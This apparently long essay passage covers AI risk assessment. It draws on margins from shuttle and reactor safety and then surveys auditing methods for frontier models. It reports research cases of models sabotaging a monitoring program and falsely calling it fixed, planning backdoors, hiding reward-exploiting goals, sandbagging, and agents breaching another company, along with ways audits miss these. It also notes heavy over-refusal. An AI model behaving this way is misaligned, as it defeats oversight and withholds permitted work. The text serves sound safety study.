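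But the people who write scenarios usually have the same experience, training and employer as the people who write the list. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour events like those they already know, or risks their own profession understands. They recommend varied teams and audits of how the scenarios are produced, and accept that the scenarios will still miss some hazards. They also warn that analysts who have imagined many disasters may underestimate the ones they have not. Students who saw a chart of reasons a car might not start similarly underestimated the reasons it left out.

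Starting from the harm can get around part of this problem. Suppose OpenAI's staff had begun with the outcome "our agents have broken into another company during a test" and worked backwards. The agents would have needed a route to the internet and enough time before anyone stopped them. Staff could have checked both without guessing the agents' motive, which was to learn how a test was scored and would have been very hard to predict.

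Someone would still have had to choose that outcome. A bank can define ruin as running out of capital or cash, then search for every cause. An AI developer has no single measure of ruin, so it has to start from a list of outcomes, which can have gaps too. That list should at least be shorter than a list of causes and easier for outsiders to check.

Publishing the scenarios would help other developers, but it creates risks that banks do not face. Attackers could learn from the scenarios, and a misaligned model might avoid the harmful actions people had prepared for and choose others. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for developers to learn from one another.

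## Leaving a margin for risks that are not on the list

Any list of scenarios will leave out some hazards. Engineers often allow for what they cannot foresee by leaving a margin. For example, the designer of a lift for ten people makes the cable strong enough for many more, and space programmes keep reserves of money, time and weight. But policies for spacecraft, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons have traditionally required no margin on the calculated chance of a disaster, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2015), a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. The paper uses the records of rockets and reactors to estimate how large the margin should be.

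### Calculating the chance of a disaster

The calculated chance usually comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *NASA Overview of PRA* (Boyer, 2018) describes it as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts start with an event that could begin an accident and follow it through each safeguard, which either works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in disaster, then add the results.

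Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in ten years. Its diesel generator fails to start one time in 100, and its operators fail to connect a spare soon enough one time in ten. The chance of the core overheating in this way is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 per year. A second path, in which a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling fails, adds 1 in 100,000, for a total of about 1 in 9,000 per year.

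Suppose the analysts overlooked a flood that knocks out the outside power and the generator together once in 1,000 years, and that the operators then have an even chance of connecting the spare. That path has a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year, more than four times the total for everything on the list. A single missing path can be more likely than all the listed ones combined, especially if it disables several safeguards at once.

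NASA's PRA for the space shuttle was a very large version of this sum. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues report in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers contributed to it. They estimated the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Ten scenarios made up about 74% of the risk, led by damage from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris. The analysts left out spacewalks, work on the ground and hazards from the cargo.

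The estimate was close to the actual record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But NASA produced this version after both losses and drew on what it learned from them, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. Benjamin and colleagues list some earlier estimates that varied widely. In 1982 a contractor relying on engineering judgement put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another contractor made more use of data and got about 1 in 35.

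### What an earlier shuttle assessment would have missed

The shuttle Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986 after hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because foam from the external fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the later PRA to calculate the shuttle's actual risk at each stage, and put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time, before anyone had learned from the accidents. They used Hamlin's model but gave the two hazards that caused the accidents the much lower probabilities that NASA assigned to them years later. By this estimate, the actual risk before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, was about five times what a detailed PRA would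 have shown, and before the 87th flight it was about three times as high.

The factor of five depends on a guess about how analysts in 1986 would have rated the two hazards. Actual estimates from the early 1980s give very different factors. If the risk was 1 in 12, the contractor who said 1 in 35 underestimated it by a factor of three, and the contractor who relied on judgement underestimated it by a factor of 80 to 800.

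Before the accidents, people at NASA knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the shuttle, but the agency underrated both hazards. Benjamin and colleagues think that extensive testing had exposed most of the unknown hazards before the first flight. The shuttle figures are therefore good evidence that organisations underrate hazards they know about, but weak evidence of how much risk comes from hazards that nobody has described.

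Benjamin and colleagues blame the low ratings partly on confidence from earlier successes. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. A vehicle with a 1 in 12 risk of loss per flight has about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights safely, while one five times safer has a 67% chance. This record was some evidence that the shuttle was safe, but not nearly enough to justify a figure like 1 in 1,000.

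### Rockets and reactors

Rockets provide more data because they fail more often. Across 19 families of launch vehicle that first flew between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. Benjamin and colleagues looked more closely at three of these families, using the number of launches each took to reach ten failures. The American Atlas took 19.

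They compared each rocket's early failure rate with the rate they attributed to known risks. The early rate was about 10 times the known-risk rate for the Soviet Soyuz and its close relative Molniya, which engineers developed very quickly early in the Cold War, and about 3 times for Atlas. For Delta, the two rates were about equal. Delta's designers had started from an existing rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

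Nobody had done a PRA for the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the lower failure rate of later years. As a result, a hazard that engineers knew about and accepted in 1957 could count as unknown if they fixed it after an early failure. Benjamin and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers got significantly different early failure rates from the same data using different methods.

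The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first detailed modern PRA, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, reactors worldwide had operated for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, or one per 5,000 years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the real risk in 1975 was four to ten times the prediction.

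If the forecast had been right, we would expect about 0.75 core melts worldwide by 2012, with about a 4% chance of three or more. The forecast was probably too low, but three accidents are too few to establish that it was too low by a factor of four. The upper estimate of ten is particularly weak because it counts years only up to the second accident, which makes the rate look high. The study was also about American reactors, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States.

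Benjamin and colleagues count just one of the three accidents, Fukushima, as the result of a known risk. Each classification is debatable:

- **Three Mile Island, 1979.** A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The President's Commission that investigated found that the control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Benjamin and colleagues call the hazard unlisted because the 1975 study did not allow for such poor instruments. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, as *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. In GAO's *Three Mile Island*, Congress's auditors added that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.
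- **Chernobyl, 1986.** Operators took dangerous actions that existing risk analyses did not cover. Analysts commonly modelled operators who failed to do something, but seldom operators who did the wrong thing.
- **Fukushima, 2011.** A tsunami flooded the plant after an earthquake. Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016), in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, write that risk analysts had generally discounted external floods, despite flooding at a French plant in 1999 and an Indian one in 2004. This makes Fukushima look underrated too. Benjamin and colleagues reply in a footnote that a single accident cannot rule out very bad luck.

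If analysts underrated the hazard at Fukushima, none of the three accidents came from a hazard they had listed and rated correctly. Siu and colleagues at the NRC recommend that analysts avoid ruling out hazards too early and warn against dismissing lessons from plants in other countries. They also found that focusing on extreme floods can lead analysts to overlook the danger of smaller ones. Inspections after Fukushima showed that floods well below the level a plant was designed for could pose significant risk if seals around pipes and cables failed.

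### Turning the ratio into a limit

The margin ratio is the allowance for unknown and underrated risks divided by the calculated risk from known ones. If the real risk is five times the calculated one, the margin ratio is 4. A safety limit applies to the real risk, so:

highest acceptable calculated risk = safety limit ÷ (1 + margin ratio)

With a limit of 1 in 100 and a margin ratio of 4, the calculated risk must not exceed 1 in 500. Benjamin and colleagues suggest ratios for different conditions, shown here with the calculated risk each would allow under the same limit.

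| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence | Highest calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Rockets and shuttle after 125 flights | 1 in 100 |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta | 1 in 200 |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management | Atlas | 1 in 300 |
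| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and inclusive management | Shuttle, if it had started with the improvements made after Columbia | 1 in 300 |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle; nuclear reactors | 1 in 500 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond existing knowledge, cost well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya | 1 in 1,000 |

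There is some separate evidence that time pressure matters. One method for estimating human error, which Benjamin and colleagues cite, multiplies the chance of a mistake by five when people continually have too little time. But the conditions in the table mostly appear together, so four or five programmes cannot show how much each contributes. The researchers also knew how each programme had turned out when they described it. They present the ratios as a guide to typical sizes. Delta's ratio of 1 is more cautious than the evidence requires, because its early failures were no more common than its known risks implied, which would justify a ratio of 0.

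A margin can change how the safety of two vehicles compares. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that NASA required Boeing and SpaceX to show that the risk to the crew of their new capsules was 1 in 270 or better, while the shuttle's figure was 1 in 90 at the end of its life. A capsule that just met the requirement would seem three times as safe as the shuttle. But with a margin ratio of 2, meaning that unlisted risks add twice the calculated risk, the real risk on its early flights would also be 1 in 90.

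A margin set as a ratio of calculated risk can also be too small. A team that leaves out half of its known hazards calculates a lower risk and so gets a smaller margin, when it needs a larger one. This is why Benjamin and colleagues limit their ratios to systems with a full probabilistic risk assessment.

The other problem is that a ratio can overstate how much a repair reduces the total risk. Benjamin and colleagues prefer a ratio to a fixed allowance because a good repair often reduces unlisted risks too. After Columbia, for example, NASA photographed the shuttle's surface in orbit, which could reveal holes from meteoroids as well as from foam. Narrow repairs do not reduce unlisted risks. Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in 500 and unlisted hazards add 4 in 500, for a total of 1 in 100. If engineers halve the calculated risk by fixing one listed part, the ratio implies a new total of 1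 in 200, but the true total is about 1 in 111 because the unlisted hazards have not changed. A repair can even add hazards. A speaker quoted by The Space Review warned that a backup system improves the calculated figure but makes the vehicle more complex, which could create an unknown way for it to fail.

### Learning from failures

The margin can shrink as people gain experience with a system. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of each launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. They attribute this to the programmes' shared policy of finding the cause of each failure and removing it by changing the vehicle's design or operation.

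The policy works only if the organisation survives its failures and can learn from them. Atlas failed ten times in 19 launches and went on to fly nearly 300 times by 1999. If each failure had destroyed a city, nobody would have allowed the second launch. For a hazard on that scale, an organisation has to learn from tests and smaller events that reveal the same weakness.

Hamlin's results also cast doubt on the smooth curve. The shuttle's risk fell in steps. It did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes, and it fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents made those causes obvious. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam to the fuel tank, more debris began to hit the shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80%.

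Millions of people use a chatbot every day, so its developer can find and correct minor faults quickly. But the developer might replace the model within months, and an accident serious enough to reveal a catastrophic hazard might be irreversible. Developers can also learn less about a more capable model from its predecessor's successful use than rocket engineers can learn about the next flight from an earlier flight of the same rocket.

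### Calculating risk from AI

A developer needs a numerical risk estimate before it can add a margin, and AI developers seldom have such estimates. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on risk estimates for frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it recommends that Anthropic adopt thresholds tied to risk.

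SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the twelve safety frameworks, has published the most detailed attempt. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each they estimated the annual damage as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

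Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to 30, the success rate to 8% and the cost per success to $250,000, the annual damage becomes $90 million. Four modest changes multiply the damage by 4.5. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who doubles each factor by mistake will get a result 16 times the true figure.

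The researchers split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, to estimate its chance of success. They first estimated the damage without AI from crime data, case studies and expert review. For one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity experts then judged how each factor would change if a model could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for this one attack, and only nine of the 43 people invited agreed to take part.

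For the other eight attacks, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates in the roles of five invented experts. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals.

In the models, AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The researchers think the decreases occurred partly because the simulated experts believed AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly because the experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which removed some of the rare, very large losses.

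Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on ransomware against small companies. Their estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold. Human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently having overlooked it. The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think comparisons between risks can help to set priorities.

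Their figures are also out of date. In October 2025 the best model solved about 55% of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks, while this year's models have broken into a hardened company network without help. The estimates for a model that can do every benchmark task are now more relevant, but the human experts were least certain about those.

Other researchers use different methods. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends setting numerical limits with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), assessors place each risk in a broad band instead of giving a precise figure, but the result still depends on their judgement. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides loss of control into misaligned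 motives, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring, and tests 13 aspects of them. These tests together may well give earlier warning than any single test, but they don't provide the probability of harm that a margin ratio requires.

### Whether AI developers could use a margin

Under the conditions in the table, a frontier developer would probably need a margin ratio of at least 4, because it works with new technology, scales it beyond what anyone fully understands, and competes to release it quickly. But a margin of 4 is of little use if two reasonable ways of calculating the known risk differ by a factor of ten, because a company could pass or fail the same limit depending on which one was used.

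The list behind the calculation is also much shorter than a full PRA's. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past, counted only economic damage, and assumed a human attacker in every scenario. OpenAI's agents had no human attacker directing them when they broke into Hugging Face, so none of the nine models would have included that hazard. The calculation also gives an estimate of zero for any kind of attack that never happened before AI, because it multiplies a starting figure of zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such threats need a different approach.

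Developers might instead compare the limit with the upper end of the range around their estimate, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives as one option. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about listed risks, but it does not replace a margin. The upper end of the shuttle's range in 2009, 1 in 59, was only about 1.4 times the central estimate, whereas the two underrated hazards had made the real risk before Challenger's last flight about five times what a PRA would have shown.

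A developer could also estimate the total risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of forecasters on how likely AI was to cause harm on various scales. The developer could compare such a forecast with the sum of the risk estimates for its own scenarios and treat the difference as a rough allowance for what the scenarios omit. But forecasters may also fail to think of some causes.

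Cybercrime is probably the best place to test a margin, because attacks are frequent and companies can survive most of them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the yearly figures, analysts can find the mistake. After several years, analysts could also calculate how far real losses usually exceed predicted ones, which would give a margin ratio based on AI data instead of rocket data. The data would be incomplete, since victims often hide attacks and criminals do not publish their failures. Analysts would also learn little from it about loss of control, for which no comparable losses exist.

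Until risk can be calculated more reliably, the conditions that call for a large margin are more useful to developers than the ratios. A board can check whether staff have enough time to finish their tests, whether a junior engineer can challenge a release, and whether a new model goes beyond what the company understands. If the answers are bad, it can delay the release or give the model less access than the test results alone would justify.

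## Testing a model without a list

A margin allows for hazards that nobody has found, but testers can also search for them. Most tests that AI developers run before a release measure something they chose in advance, such as how many hacking tasks a model can complete. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that such tests can detect only what their designers meant to measure. In open-ended testing, people explore a model without preset risk categories and report anything that looks wrong.

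A tester might ask a new model about her garden and notice that it keeps discouraging her from asking a neighbour for help. Tests for weapons or hacking would not have led to that conversation. But she can't tell from one conversation how common the behaviour is, so she needs an ordinary test, which software can now build quickly. A researcher names a behaviour, and Bloom, a tool from Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Developers need both kinds of testing because they cannot measure a behaviour until somebody has noticed it.

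### What a serious commitment would contain

All twelve developers scored 10% or less on SaferAI's criteria for finding unknown risks, but the criteria usefully describe what a developer could promise. Under them, a developer looks for unknown risks before deploying a frontier model, using its own staff and outsiders. For each team, it states how much time, money and access the testers get and what expertise they need, and explains why this is enough. The testers may find a new kind of risk or a change in a listed one. For example, a model that can take in much longer inputs may get better at unfamiliar tasks, which could make it more dangerous in a domain the developer already tracks.

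Stelling and colleagues also expect a new finding to trigger further risk modelling, sometimes in several domains at once. If testers see a model pursuing intermediate goals, such as keeping its access to a system, analysts should revisit every scenario in which that would matter. There was no such process for the people who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, so their remark never led to a test.

A workable process might start with the tester saving the conversation and describing the behaviour in plain words, without forcing it into an existing category. A colleague then tries to reproduce the behaviour, and a tool such as Bloom measures how often it happens. Analysts work out what harm could follow. Finally, a named person adds the behaviour to the operating list, keeps it under observation or drops it, and records why.

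In the frameworks that SaferAI scored, executives usually have the final say on risk. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks, and Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the last word to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with evaluation findings. Executives should decide on releases, since they answer for the results. But if they also decide whether a strange finding counts, they can dismiss one that stands in the way of a release before anyone has studied it. It would be safer to let testers add an entry and require executives to give a written reason for overriding it.

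In 2025, Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 using AI agents that held hundreds of probing conversations with the model in parallel. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agents found, among other things, a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drifted towards spirituality and gratitude. Anthropic described the state in the model's system card and by that August was testing OpenAI's models for "Spirituality & Gratitude", apparently as a result. The behaviour seems harmless and would fail most of OpenAI's five criteria for a tracked risk, so a company that recorded only severe hazards would have ignored it.

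### How an automated audit works

Human testers are slow, and a model can go wrong in a huge number of ways. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates much of this testing. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. An auditor model then plays every part except that of the model under test. Anthropic explains that the auditor writes the user's messages, invents tools and their results, and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores each transcript, and people read the most interesting ones. Researchers used Petri to run 111 seed instructions on 14 frontier models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and help with misuse.

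Petri still starts from a list, because someone has to write the seeds. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), staff brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They try rough drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, then read the transcripts and revise. This is much like filling in a risk register, and it probably has some of the same gaps.

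A register entry has to name a failure, but a Petri seed only has to set up a situation, so the model can fail in a way the seed's author never imagined. The judge's scoring can also pick up unexpected behaviour. Most of its 38 default dimensions describe familiar problems, but one rates how bizarre the model's behaviour is, and a transcript can score highly on it even if nobody predicted what the model would do.

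*Petri 2.0* added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, including some about collusion between agents. The scores depend heavily on the mix of seeds, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a model misbehaves in real use. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that the auditor's ability also limits what it can find. A clean report from a weak auditor on a much stronger model is therefore not very reassuring. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the auditor's results can also change with the background material it receives. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic's changes to make the scenarios more realistic reduced this suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47%.

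### Searching for a planted flaw

A team that finds three problems in a model cannot tell how many others it missed. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit weaknesses in how its answers earned rewards. Training had taught the model to conceal this. Four teams searched without knowing what was there, and three found the objective. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the study also analysed eight auditing techniques.

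Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent, which won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic says the agents' tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to winning, and an outside tester who can only chat with a model has neither. The 42% may slightly overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same game while developing it.

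The agent that audited Claude Opus 4 did better in a different trial, finding seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to check.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of games. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, inventing citations or trying to make users emotionally attached. Further training made the models less likely to reveal the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It won a game if any of its ten final guesses was right.

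| Tool given to the agent | What it does | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Lets the agent write messages and instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | Describes the 50 Petri conversations rated most concerning or bizarre | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | Alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | Makes the model begin its answers with chosen words | 51.6% |
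| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | Has the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |

The helper model produced many varied prompts. Without it, the last three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them or used them badly. Variety seems to matter more than how clever any single probe is, and managers of human testers could apply the same lesson.

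User sampling, in which a model writes the user's messages, can expose behaviour that direct questions miss. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent testing it rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, since it had no reason to pretend to work at Anthropic. With user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked there. The agent followed up on this and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

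Petri's summaries lowered the agent's average success rate but helped with some behaviours. The agent identified a model that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. It identified a model with strong views on animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others did, and many pursued ideas from the summaries.

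The agents also misread good evidence. In one case, the summaries directly described a model growing far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents took this for sycophancy and lost. People who have a taxonomy available are likely to make the same mistake.

The tools were much less effective on harder models. Averaged across the tools, agents won 51% of games when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against revealing it. They won 22% when the models had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against revealing it, and on these models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Even 22% is a generous estimate in one respect, because the agent knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

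### Reading the strangest transcripts

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three copies of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless models in the test. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI output, one saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

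Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models and got all five right. Petri's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, hid this evidence. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and the ratings for bizarre behaviour were especially useful. Reading every transcript in two hours would have left less than four seconds for each, so the result depended largely on which ones he chose to read.

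The game was easier than a real audit. The saboteurs had not learned to hide, and Bowman knew to look for sabotage, which made the game more like a test for a named hazard. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed", one model continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

The number of conversations also limits what an audit can find. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 1,000. An audit of 2,100 conversations has an 88% chance of containing the flaw at least once. But if the flaw appears only in medical conversations, at the same rate of one in 1,000, and a tenth of the audit is about medicine, the chance falls to 19%. A model that holds a million medical conversations a day would show the flaw about 1,000 times a day. Anthropic has published research on forecasting such rare behaviour from small samples.

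A flaw that needs an unusual trigger is even harder to find by talking to a model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even when nobody knows the trigger. The method worked in controlled settings, but its developers have not yet compared it with other ways of auditing.

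Testers can also flag harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team of three or four people looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. After 160 combined hours, they judged one of five models correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which had decoy quirks such as a fondness for double negatives. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two of the five right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

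### Planted and natural flaws

Success in these games may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. But Taylor and colleagues note that a team trying to fool testers can make a flaw harder to find than an accidental one. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a detection rate of 42% or 58% on planted flaws is not a reliable estimate for natural ones.

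Testers do find natural flaws, such as emergent misalignment. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. These findings are good evidence that searching for flaws is worthwhile, but they don't show how much testers miss. A developer could roughly estimate that by comparing the findings of two separate teams, as with lists of hazards.

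### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Testers usually have the old model as well as the new one, so they can look for differences between the two instead of faults. Researchers call this model diffing. In the simplest method, they give both models the same prompts, and another AI model reads the answers and suggests how they differ. It might suggest that the new model is more likely to endorse a user's plans. Testers then check this on fresh prompts, since some of the differences in a long list will be due to chance. If the new model endorses a risky plan in 300 of 1,000 fresh cases and the old one did so in 120, the model's behavior has changed, whether or not anyone had listed sycophancy as a risk.

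Comparing the answers themselves, and not just users' reactions to them, might well have revealed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared this method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks complex data into recognisable features. The two methods performed about equally well overall and had different strengths, so a developer with little time could reasonably start with the simple one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) examines the models' internals instead of their answers and aims to find "unknown unknowns". It extends an earlier technique to pairs of models with different internal designs, which matters because new releases often change the design.

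Comparing two versions of a model cannot reveal a fault they share. Nearly every update also changes thousands of things on purpose, so someone still has to judge which differences are bad. Comparing models from different companies can help find shared faults. Researchers on an Anthropic fellowship programme, working with the Thinking Machines Lab, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and even models from the same company, responded very differently to many of them. By examining these disagreements, the researchers found contradictions and ambiguities in the written rules for how a model should behave.

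### Testing another company's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment. Of OpenAI's models, o3 was the most robust, while the other three were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping to the developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts.

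The exercise seems to have added little to either company's list of hazards. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities. Anthropic did test some areas that OpenAI had not prioritised, including whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, but OpenAI described the results as further confirmation that its models behaved well. The exercise may have added little because the companies think alike, or because each ran tests it had designed for its own models, with only minor changes. OpenAI could access the Claude models only through the public interface, and it warned against sweeping conclusions.

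Swapping tests is still an easy way to use another team's ideas about what to test for, and it would be more useful before a release than after one. Government testers already do this to some extent. UK AISI has tested three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, as research assistants at a simulated AI company, where they had chances to sabotage the research.

### Behaviour that appears only in groups

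Nearly all of this testing involves one model at a time. Petri's newer seeds cover collusion, but the auditor writes the other agents' messages, so the test shows how a model responds to a scripted partner. A conversation with a single agent could not have produced the shared message board that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face.

Researchers have done little testing of groups of AI agents. *Survey of multi agent LLM evaluations* found only 32 papers that evaluate several agents together. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a good result for one agent does not guarantee a good result for a team.

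To learn how a thousand agents behave together, a developer has to run about a thousand agents and read what they write to each other. OpenAI's hacking evaluation in July 2026 could have served as an open-ended test of group behaviour if OpenAI had contained the agents properly and assigned someone to read the agents' message board.

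## Learning from incidents and use after release

A popular model's first week of public use involves more people and situations than testers can cover in months, so some hazards will first appear after release. A risk register starts from a hazard that somebody has thought of, whereas in surveillance, staff collect reports of things that went wrong, look for a pattern and then ask what caused it. Surveillance can therefore find hazards that nobody imagined, but only if somebody notices the events and reports them.

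### Side effects that drug trials miss

Drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure.

Regulators therefore collect spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a drug has done harm. Britain began its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. One report proves little, because patients fall ill for many reasons, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Analysts get around this by comparing reports with other reports. The measure they use for the Yellow Card database, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE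 reporting system dataset*, is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose a regulator has these reports:

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 10 | 500 | 2% |
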